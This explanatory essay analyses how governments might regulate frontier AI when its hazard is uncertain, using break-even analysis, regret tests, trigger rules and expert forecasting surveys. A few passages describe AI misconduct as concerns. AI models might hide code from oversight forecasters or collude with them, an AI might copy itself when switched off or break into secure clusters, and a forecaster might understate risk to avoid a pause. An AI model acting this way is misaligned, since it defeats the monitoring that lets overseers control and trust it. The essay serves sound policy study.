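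Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies can sell. Process regulation governs how developers work, and in their comparison it resembles a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty about a hazard can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

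They propose 15 goals for such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had at least partly adopted 14 of these goals as of February 2025, and the United Kingdom only one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

Some opponents of this view want much the same information as its supporters. Casper and colleagues criticise an article by 17 researchers who argued that governments should adopt highly committal policies only if the risks meet a high standard of evidence. But the 17 also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though they didn't specify what regulators should do. The two sides disagree mostly about whether reporting should be compulsory and how much evidence a stronger rule would need.

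A government that adopts the example rule without knowing the true hazard can expect a net benefit of $30 million a year. If it knew the truth, it would adopt the rule only if the hazard were high, and would have a 20% chance of gaining $606 million a year, for an expected benefit of about $121 million. Perfect information would therefore be worth up to $91 million a year. Real reports would be worth less because they would leave some doubt, and a government should not spend more on them than it expects to gain from better decisions.

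Casper and colleagues consider the burden of extra paperwork negligible compared with the risks, partly because leading developers have already promised to do some of the most burdensome work, such as risk assessments. But if companies would do this work anyway, a rule requiring it adds little to what they learn, as well as little to their burden. The rule's main benefit would then be forcing them to publish results they would rather withhold.

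Companies also worry that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. Reporting duties are also easier than a ban to justify to people who doubt the risk.

### Slowing down to gain time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about its risks and how to reduce them accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to a danger that has already arrived. The biorisk survey is an example, since AI matched top virologists years before most of the experts expected.

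Reporting rules produce evidence sooner, but a government or an industry could also slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made that case in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI was starting to help build better AI across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

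Developers know more than outsiders about what their systems can do, so their concern is some evidence of danger. But they could also gain from an agreement that made it harder for competitors to catch up. Outside evaluators would help with both the gap in knowledge and the conflict of interest, because they could check the companies' claims.

A slowdown delays the benefits of better AI. In an invented example, a medical AI system would save 5,000 lives a year, so delaying it by six months would lead to 2,500 deaths, which are as irreversible as deaths in a catastrophe. If the slowdown reduced the risk of an epidemic as much as the two safeguards in the biorisk survey, it would save about 850 lives a year, assuming an epidemic killed only the survey's minimum number of people. At that rate, it would take almost three years to save as many lives as the delay lost. If an average epidemic killed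 two million people, as Righetti's figures imply, it would take less than two months.

Regulating early may prevent some benefits altogether, not just delay them. Gans (2024) cites a study of medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35% after a court case threatened to make more companies liable for faulty products. This suggests that even the prospect of a rule can discourage research, although patents are an imperfect measure of useful inventions and the study doesn't show how many patients lost out.

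### Which precaution reduces the harm

Nordhaus's most useful objection to the dismal theorem is that it does not include any policies. An asteroid that could destroy civilisation may account for most of the expected loss, but that is no reason to spend money on policies that cannot deflect it. In the example rule, adding a small chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe doubled the expected benefit only because the rule was assumed to work as well against the worst disasters as against smaller ones. If it did nothing to prevent the worst disasters, its expected benefit would still be about $180 million.

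A precaution can also make the worst outcomes more likely. Weitzman asked how the extreme risks of climate change compared with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). He wanted urgent research on geoengineering as an emergency measure but warned that it might have nasty side effects. For AI, the equivalent is Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about dependence on a few models. If the example rule increased the chance of the $100 trillion catastrophe by 18%, the extra expected loss would cancel the $180 million benefit. And if both regulating and not regulating had unlimited expected losses, the theorem couldn't show which was worse.

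Some people would avoid these probabilities by choosing the policy with the smallest possible regret, but they would still have to estimate how each policy would turn out. Weitzman doubted that anyone should apply his principle literally, since it might stop all progress. He ended by asking how much it would cost to make the tail thinner and how much of the danger that would remove. For AI, precautions against an epidemic could include a licensing law, a delay in releasing new models and a stockpile of vaccines. To choose among them, a government would need to forecast how each would affect the worst epidemics.

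## The view that rules can be chosen without settling the hazard's probability

Two officials can disagree about the chance of a catastrophe and still agree on a rule. If the rule is worth its cost whenever the yearly chance is above 0.83%, an official who puts that chance at 1% and one who puts it at 5% should both support the rule. Policy analysts have methods for finding out when such disagreements matter and for writing rules that take effect only if the danger turns out to be large.

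### The hazard at which a rule breaks even

An analyst usually estimates the hazard first and then works out the net benefit. In break-even analysis, the analyst sets the net benefit to zero and works out the hazard instead:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × policy effect × implementation)

The example rule for AI developers costs $150 million a year, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. With a policy effect of 30% and 60% implementation, the rule prevents 18% of the expected loss. Dividing $150 million by $18 billion (18% of $100 billion) gives a break-even probability of 0.83% a year, and an official only has to judge whether the hazard's probability is above or below that.

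The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that US agencies should use this method whenever they can't quantify a rule's benefits. He had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and that office's guidance already recommended the method. Rules often lack these figures. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, 11 of the 30 major rules in one category that the White House reviewed in fiscal year 2023 did not quantify either costs or benefits.

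Sunstein thinks the method works best when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits. The example rule passes if everyone accepts that the hazard's probability is at least 1%, and fails if everyone accepts that it is at most 0.5%. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.2%, the agency can't use the method to tell whether the rule passes, because that range includes the break-even point.

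Agencies have often used break-even analysis for rules against terrorism. Sunstein lists these two among many examples.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Assumed loss from one attack | Rule breaks even if it prevents one attack every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic readers for port workers' identity cards | $26.5 million | $3.47 billion | 131 years |
| Controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into bombs | $95.5 million | $1.35 billion | 14 years |

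The loss in the second row is the estimated cost of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. When the Department of Homeland Security proposed the fertiliser rule in 2011, the bombing was the only ammonium nitrate attack of its size in US history. Someone with no expertise in terrorism could see that it was optimistic to expect the rule to prevent one such attack every 14 years.

The same calculation can show that a disagreement about AI doesn't affect the decision. At the $9 million per life that Sunstein cites, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would cost $900 billion. If the example rule worked equally well against such epidemics, its break-even probability would be about 0.09% a year. The biorisk experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, so the rule's benefits would exceed its costs at either figure. This assumes that the 30% policy effect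 applies to all human-caused epidemics, including those that don't involve AI. An official who thought the experts' lower figure was ten times too high would still reject the rule.

### Doubts about the other parts of the forecast

The rule would break even if it prevented one attack on a port every 131 years, but that figure doesn't show what share of attacks the card readers would stop. If they stopped one in ten, the rule would break even only if terrorists would otherwise carry out a $3.47 billion attack every 13 years. Farrow and Shapiro (2009) criticised the Department of Homeland Security's break-even analyses for leaving important assumptions implicit.

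The expected loss from a hazard can also be uncertain. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a proposal to make US citizens show a passport or similar document when entering by land from Canada or Mexico. They took the expected yearly loss from terrorism from an insurance model that covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets. At the model's standard level of risk, the rule would have to reduce terrorism losses by 7% to 13% to cover its cost of $360 million a year, depending on how deaths and injuries were valued. When they also halved or doubled the risk and used a narrower measure of the cost of injuries, the range widened to between 3.5% and 35%.

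LaTourrette and Willis then tried the simpler method of counting prevented attacks, using a nuclear explosion and a slightly higher cost for the rule. With the model's average loss of $42 billion, the rule would need to prevent one explosion every 100 years to justify its cost. With the largest loss, $625 billion, it would need to prevent one every 1,400 years. By the same arithmetic, the smallest loss, $2 billion, would require one every five years. An agency that reported only one of these figures could make the rule look like a bargain or a waste of money. They also point out that counting one kind of attack does not account for terrorists who respond to a rule by switching to another kind.

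The example rule has the same weakness. This table shows its break-even probability for different losses and policy effects, with implementation still at 60%.

| Loss from one catastrophe | Policy effect 10% | Policy effect 30% | Policy effect 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Over 100% | 83% | 50% |
| $10 billion | 25% | 8.3% | 5% |
| $100 billion | 2.5% | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.25% | 0.083% | 0.05% |

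The first row is relevant to existing law. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If the example rule prevented only catastrophes that barely met the financial threshold, such a catastrophe would have to be almost certain every year for the rule to break even. A break-even probability is therefore useful only if analysts publish it for a range of losses and policy effects.

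A single break-even figure also fails if the policy effect varies with the hazard. An analyst who used the average policy effect of 30% would get a break-even probability of 0.83% and recommend the rule, even if the rule worked too poorly in the dangerous world to cover its cost.

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk can set reliable limits on it. He cites agencies that failed to foresee terrorists using passenger jets as weapons or a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Years without a disaster can strengthen officials' belief that the danger is negligible.

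Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. In the example, an official who did so would reject the rule because the safer world is more likely, even though the average harm exceeds the break-even point. The official needs to judge the average harm, which depends heavily on how likely and how bad the dangerous world is.

Sunstein accepts that in a few cases, perhaps including some rules meant to prevent financial crises, regulators may know too little even for break-even analysis. But he thinks a general presumption against regulating in such cases would be arbitrary, since the benefits could be very large. He thinks agencies should at least state the conditions under which a rule would be worthwhile. If an agency publishes the claim that the example rule is worthwhile when the hazard's probability exceeds 0.83%, critics can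 challenge that specific claim, even if nobody can prove it.

### Comparing policies across many possible worlds

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. The analyst builds a model and tests each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions to find the conditions in which the policy does badly. The analyst then revises the policy to work better in those conditions.

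One way to compare the results is by regret, the difference between what a policy achieves in a given world and what the best policy for that world would have achieved. The table gives the yearly regret for the example rule.

| | Dangerous world (4.2% hazard) | Safer world (0.2% hazard) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | $0 | $114 million | $114 million |
| Do not adopt it | $606 million | $0 | $606 million |

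A government that wants to minimize its maximum regret should adopt the rule, because adopting it would lose $114 million a year in the safer world, while rejecting it would forgo $606 million a year in the dangerous one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes how Iverson (2012) applied the same test to climate policy without assigning probabilities to different values for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases or how much damage warming does.

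An older test, max-min, selects the policy with the best result in the worst possible world. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* criticises this test as often too conservative. In the example, the dangerous world is the worst one, and the rule's benefit there is $756 million a year. A government using max-min would therefore adopt the rule even if it cost $750 million a year, no matter how unlikely the dangerous world was.

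Minimising the maximum regret is less extreme, but it would still justify the rule at a cost of up to $396 million a year, more than twice its expected benefit of $180 million. That limit is the average of the benefits in the two worlds, $756 million and $36 million. With two policies and two worlds, an analyst who uses the regret test without stating a probability makes the same choice as one who gives each world a 50% chance. The original estimate gave the world with the larger benefit only a 20% chance.

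The break-even chance of the dangerous world is more informative than the regret table. The rule's expected benefits exceed its costs if that chance is above about 16%. At a 2% chance, the rule would lose about $100 million a year on average, but the regret table would be the same.

The result also depends on which worlds the analyst includes, and adding a single world can reverse the decision even if nobody thinks that world is likely. Suppose someone adds a world with a 4.2% hazard in which the rule backfires, perhaps by making everyone depend on a few AI models, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. If the policy effect there is −20%, the rule adds $504 million to the expected loss and costs $150 million, so the regret from adopting it is $654 million a year. That exceeds the $606 million regret from not adopting it, so not adopting the rule now has the smallest maximum regret.

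Counting the cases in which a policy succeeds doesn't avoid this problem. At a hazard of 1%, the example rule pays for itself in five of the 12 combinations in the break-even table. If the analyst leaves out the $1 billion row, it pays for itself in five of nine, so the success rate rises from 42% to 56% even though the hazard and the rule are the same.

Robust decision making is more useful for improving a policy than for proving that one is right. Suppose the most expensive duties account for half the cost of the example rule but only a sixth of its policy effect. Without them, the rule would cost $75 million a year and have a policy effect of 25%. Its net benefit would be $555 million in the dangerous world, $51 million less than the full rule's, and it would lose $45 million in the safer world. Its largest regret is $51 million, compared with $114 million for the full rule. It also does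 better than the full rule on average if the dangerous world has a 20% chance, so people could support it whether or not they think probabilities should be used.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to the method. To apply the method fully to AI regulation, analysts would need a model of how each policy affects the risk, and the cybercrime models show how hard it is to build one. Analysts wouldn't have to agree on which hazard is most likely, but they would still have to decide which hazards are plausible enough to include.

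### Rules that wait for a signal

A government can also pass a rule now and delay the duties it imposes until evidence shows that the danger is large. In the example, a perfect and immediate signal would raise the expected net benefit from $30 million to $121.2 million a year, as much as knowing the true hazard would.

No real signal is perfect. A test may miss a dangerous ability, or it may raise an alarm about a harmless one. The expected yearly value of a trigger in the example, in millions of dollars, is:

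121.2 × chance of an alarm in the dangerous world − 91.2 × chance of an alarm in the safer world

| Signal | Chance of an alarm in the dangerous world | Chance of an alarm in the safer world | Expected net benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $121.2 million |
| Good | 80% | 20% | $78.7 million |
| Poor | 50% | 40% | $24.1 million |
| None (duties apply from the start) | 100% | 100% | $30 million |

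Waiting for a good signal is worth $48.7 million a year more than applying the duties at once, so the government could reasonably spend up to that amount each year to produce one. With the poor signal, it would do better not to wait.

A signal can also come too late. Over ten years, a perfect signal would give an average net benefit of $97 million a year if it arrived after two years, but only $24 million if it arrived after eight. Even after a prompt signal, companies need time to comply. Farms had at least two years to meet the FDA's produce rule, and a dangerous AI model could spread much faster than that. A trigger rule might therefore have to require companies to prepare their safeguards before the signal arrives.

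Whoever controls the measurement may also have reasons to avoid raising an alarm. A company that expects costly duties above a certain test score can choose easier tests, search less hard for dangerous abilities or postpone testing until after a release. Officials may hesitate to raise an alarm too, since a false one would anger a large industry. Independent testing would help with the company's incentives but not necessarily with the officials' reluctance.

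Regulators can catch more real dangers by lowering the threshold, but they will also get more false alarms. In the example, they should lower it as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms comes with at least 0.75 of a percentage point more detection. If the dangerous world had a 5% chance instead of 20%, that gain would have to be at least about 3.6 points. They can't choose the best threshold without some idea of how likely the dangerous world is, which the trigger was supposed to make unnecessary.

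Regulators can at least make the response to a given signal consistent. *CENTRY* (2026) proves that if a rule has rising thresholds and its duties never get weaker from one threshold to the next, a higher risk rating can't lead to a weaker response. This isn't guaranteed if a computer system learns the policy from data. The proof doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

### If-then commitments and compute thresholds

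Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put stated safeguards in place or stop if an AI model gains a stated dangerous ability. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer must be able to prevent people from stealing or misusing the model. Holden Karnofsky promoted this approach in 2024 in work for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The approach resembles the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks, and a government could turn such promises into law.

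People who disagree about how soon AI will gain an ability can still agree on an if-then commitment, because the safeguards cost little until AI gains it. The biorisk experts, for instance, expected AI to match top virologists years later than it did, but a rule tied to the test result would still have taken effect on time. The developer and regulator still have to judge how dangerous the ability is. If it raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe to only 0.5%, the example rule would cost more than it saved even after AI gained the ability.

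*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm, so that regulators can compare companies. Analysts would use risk models like those for cybercrime to work out which benchmark scores correspond to a given level of expected harm. This would make the judgement about danger explicit, but any errors in the risk model would carry over into the threshold.

Most thresholds in AI policy so far have used something easier to measure than dangerous behaviour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that, as of January 2025, they mainly concerned the computation used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have used a training cost of $100 million as well as computation. A developer can estimate both before training begins, so regulators don't have to wait for dangerous behaviour to appear. These thresholds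 also exempt small companies that couldn't afford to comply.

However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges that computation and cost are imperfect proxies for risk. In the example, developers would train very large models in both the safer and the dangerous world. If they are equally likely to cross a compute threshold in either world, a crossing is no evidence of which world is real, and waiting for one can't be worth more than the $30 million a year from applying the duties at once. The threshold helps regulators decide which companies a rule should cover, but not whether the rule is needed.

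Casper and colleagues defend compute and cost thresholds as a stopgap until governments can evaluate AI risks well. They think these crude measures are good enough for requiring large models to be registered, because registering a harmless model does little damage. For a ban on releasing certain models, they would want careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators could change. The distinction is sensible because a false alarm does far more harm when it stops a product than when it leads to paperwork.

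### Forecasts as a trigger

A test can trigger a rule only after a model has gained the ability it tests for, which may be too late. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026), the Yale economist Jason Abaluck proposed using disaster forecasts as the trigger instead. A government agency or an outside body would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months.

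If the estimated risk crossed a threshold, the laboratory would have to pause development of its most advanced models, and people could then carry out a detailed audit. The laboratory could resume development once the estimated risk of doing so had stayed low enough for a fixed period. The forecasts would assume that the planned research went ahead, because otherwise a system that predicted a regulatory pause might report a low risk and so prevent the pause.

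Abaluck does not set a threshold, but says that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly call for immediate action. A threshold could be calculated with break-even analysis if someone estimated the cost and effect of a pause. One of his example events is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people. At $9 million per life, a million deaths would cost $9 trillion. Suppose that delaying a model would cost $20 billion and halve the risk of such an incident. The delay would be worthwhile if the risk was above about 0.44%.

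At that threshold, the forecasting systems would have to distinguish reliably between a risk of 0.3% and one of 0.6%. Checking this would take thousands of comparable events. Abaluck instead proposes testing the systems on questions that can be checked more often, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and minor security failures, and comparing their accuracy with that of superforecasters and prediction markets. He finds that language models still forecast less accurately than superforecasters, so he would also use human forecasts until the models catch up.

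Such tests could show whether inside information improves forecasts of AI progress. They would be weaker evidence about forecasts of disasters, since Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superforecasters' records apply to those too. The forecasts that matter most would also be the hardest to check, because if a high estimate led to a pause, nobody would find out what would have happened without one.

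Laboratories would have a strong reason to hide worrying research from the forecasting systems. Abaluck recommends audits of the information laboratories provide, with penalties ranging from fines to loss of permission to train models and criminal charges. The AI models might also hide code, or collude with the systems that assess them. He would reduce that risk by using forecasting systems from several sources and not telling the laboratories which ones, but he doubts that anyone could rule out concealment by AI models. To protect trade secrets, the systems would run in secure environments and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

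The agency would also need a rule for combining forecasts of different disasters. Abaluck mentions using the highest probability as one option. But if an epidemic and a cyberattack each had a 0.3% chance and would do equal harm, the highest probability would be below a 0.44% threshold even though the combined risk was nearly 0.6%. Adding the expected harms would avoid this, but the agency would have to estimate the loss from each disaster as well as its probability.

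Every forecast would need a definition precise enough for people to agree afterwards whether the event had happened. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards, and forecasters estimate the chance of a million deaths by June 2029 from an incident to which access to the model substantially contributed. Investigators could probably count the deaths, but they might never establish how much access to the model had contributed.

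## Can the hazard from frontier AI be defined and forecast?

Any forecast of the hazard from frontier AI needs a precise definition of that hazard, whether or not a regulator uses the forecast as a trigger. People define the hazard in at least four ways: as an ability that an AI model gains, a recorded incident, an amount of harm, or a loss of human control. Forecasters can check a prediction of cybercrime losses against each year's records, but they can't check a prediction of a loss of control this way, and they don't agree on what would count as one.

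### Four definitions

An ability is the easiest hazard to check, because researchers can test a model before anyone gets hurt. But a dangerous ability doesn't always lead to harm. After its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had changed the economy just as profoundly. According to Hadshar, this assumption raised the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's from 2% to 6%. Both medians still imply that even a huge advance in ability would probably not end in extinction.

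Incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, are common enough for forecasters to learn from, but the total depends on what people include. The same difficulty arose in the tournament's questions on biological weapons, where Williams reports that forecasters disagreed about whether to count only confirmed attacks or also attempts and suspected attacks. Most counted only attacks that would have met the question's criteria, which gave a historical rate of zero for most types of attack. Forecasters who start from zero have to rely on judgement, but including attempts gives them the rate of a different event from the one in the question.

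Defining the hazard by a threshold of deaths or financial damage is closer to what a cost-benefit calculation needs, but the forecast depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In January 2025, the Metaculus forecast for *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was a 75% chance of an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for a similar event with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage was 40%. The higher threshold is probably the main reason for the gap, though opinions may also have shifted in those nine months.

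Thresholds like these can be met by either deaths or monetary damage, so the probability depends largely on which condition is easier to meet. Forecasters have used one definition that requires 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and another that requires a million deaths or $100 billion. At Sunstein's $9 million per life, 50 deaths are worth $450 million, so the first definition's damage threshold is over 200 times its death threshold. A million deaths are worth $9 trillion, so the second definition's death threshold is 90 times its damage threshold.

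Loss of human control is the hardest hazard to turn into a forecasting question. A reader of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, couldn't tell whether one of its criteria described an AI that starts new copies of itself when someone switches one off, or an AI that breaks into secure computing clusters and runs there. The reader thought the second would take a team of human engineers. Two forecasters who agreed completely about the future could still answer 50% and 1% because they read the criterion differently.

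Defining the hazard by a number of deaths could leave out an AI taking control, since that might not kill many people. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes another route to catastrophe that a search for a single disaster could miss. In this scenario, AI causes several harms, such as disinformation and a growing concentration of wealth and power, which make one another worse until together they are catastrophic.

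### How the definition changes the verdict on a rule

The EU AI Act mixes these definitions. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths, a sum of money or a time period, so a forecaster would have to add them.

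In practice, the law starts from capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents.

Suppose these duties cut the true number of incidents from 100 a year to 80, and the reporting duty raises the share that reaches the public record from 40% to 90%. The table shows what different forecasters would find. All the figures are invented.

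| What the forecaster counts | Without the duties | With the duties | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models above the compute threshold each year | 20 | 20 | None |
| Incidents on the public record each year | 40 | 72 | 80% more harm |
| Yearly chance of an event that kills at least 50 people | 4% | 3% | 25% less harm |
| Yearly chance that people permanently lose control of an AI | 0.1% | 0.1% | None |

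The number of large models stays the same because the duties don't stop anyone from training one. Recorded incidents rise even though actual incidents fall, so a forecaster who relied on the record would conclude that the law had made AI more dangerous. The FDA dealt with a similar gap by estimating the number of illnesses missing from its outbreak records. An AI regulator would need an estimate of under-reporting from before the duties began, which would be hard to reconstruct later.

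The death threshold does reflect the improvement, but only in a forecast, because a few decades of actual events couldn't show whether the yearly chance was 4% or 3%.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians for the risk from AI.

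| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of 35 for 2030 and about six for 2100. Only about 30 AI experts answered, and the organisers had recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, whose staff probably worry about it more than most.

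The teams disagreed mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. Sceptics argued that people would defend themselves and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill the millions who live in remote places. Others replied that an AI could use many methods, including biological weapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. The point about remote places counts more against extinction than against a catastrophe that kills 10% of people. This may partly explain why the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100 was less than a fifth of their estimate for catastrophe.

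The tournament rewarded long-range forecasts based on how well participants predicted one another's answers. The five AI experts who did best at this gave a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, much closer to the superforecasters' figure than to the other experts'. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who are a small group and often discuss forecasts together. The two groups predicted experts' answers equally well. The low median among the top-scoring experts therefore might not mean that better forecasters see less risk.

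The overall estimates also didn't fit well with the more specific ones. Williams reports that seven biorisk experts gave a combined 1.01% chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.012%. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and biological attacks. Perhaps one group didn't reconcile its overall estimate with its specific ones. Or the experts may have been considering routes to extinction that the specific questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own.

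The biggest problem for a regulator is that the tournament asked for the probability of each disaster taking everything into account, including future policy. Some teams gave successful regulation as a reason for a low forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 2% chance without regulation and a 0.5% chance with it, and that governments are 80% likely to regulate. The forecaster should answer 0.8%. A government that mistook 0.8% for the risk without regulation would understate that risk by more than half, and might then decide that no regulation was needed.

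### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The catastrophe question was worded much like the tournament's, but the panel answered it separately for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

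| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Even with rapid progress, these experts gave a lower chance of catastrophe by 2100 than the 12% from the tournament's AI experts. The institute recruited different people for the two groups, and in different ways, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Some panelists thought smaller disasters would lead governments to introduce protections before anything killed 10% of humanity. So these figures, like the tournament's, partly depend on guesses about regulation.

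A government needs the probability of rapid progress to combine the two columns into one hazard estimate. An earlier wave of the survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. It corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake.

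The difference is large enough to matter. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 10% to say so if it doesn't. The panellist could reasonably answer the question with 26%, the average share, or 10%, the most likely share, but neither matches the 20% chance they give rapid progress. Some panellists probably also misread the question as a simpler one and answered that. If all other progress counts as slow, raising the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 50% raises the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from 0.17% to 0.54%.

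### Smaller disasters

The panel also forecast whether an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon and transport accidents ranked lower. A rule against biological misuse would therefore do little about most of the events these forecasters had in mind.

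The experts' 62% is equivalent to about 4% a year if the risk is constant. At that rate, the expected loss is $18 million a year if the event kills 50 people and does no other damage, but $4 billion a year if it does $100 billion in damage. The example rule for AI developers costs $150 million a year and prevents 18% of the expected loss, which is about $3 million a year in the first case and $720 million in the second. The same forecast could make the rule look like a waste of money or an obvious success, because it gives so little information about how bad the event would be.

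Another survey got much higher numbers, even though its definition of catastrophe sounds more demanding. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The highest figure in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) is 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. By comparison, the panel's medians imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of any AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

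Part of the difference may come from the intangible harms, which the panel's question left out, and from MIT's assumption of no extra precautions. MIT's figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. They are hard to combine because the risks clearly overlap. The category for dangerous capabilities includes weapons development and hacking, which also have a category of their own, so a government that added up the 24 risks would count some catastrophes twice. It also couldn't treat the 18 risks as independent, which would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years if each had a 10% chance.

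MIT's experts also rated the risks assuming that organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The number of risks rated above 10% fell from 18 to five, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

### Forecasts that records can check

Cybercrime is the panel's best-defined hazard, because the FBI publishes total reported losses each year. These rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts' median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. With rapid progress, they gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion by 2031.

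If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $85 billion in 2031. Both medians for that year are lower, so the experts expected growth to slow even if AI improved rapidly. This is slightly surprising because some of them argued that AI favours attackers. The totals don't separate losses caused by AI from other losses, because they cover all cyber-enabled crime that victims report. A campaign to encourage reporting would therefore raise them, just as a reporting duty would raise the count of AI incidents.

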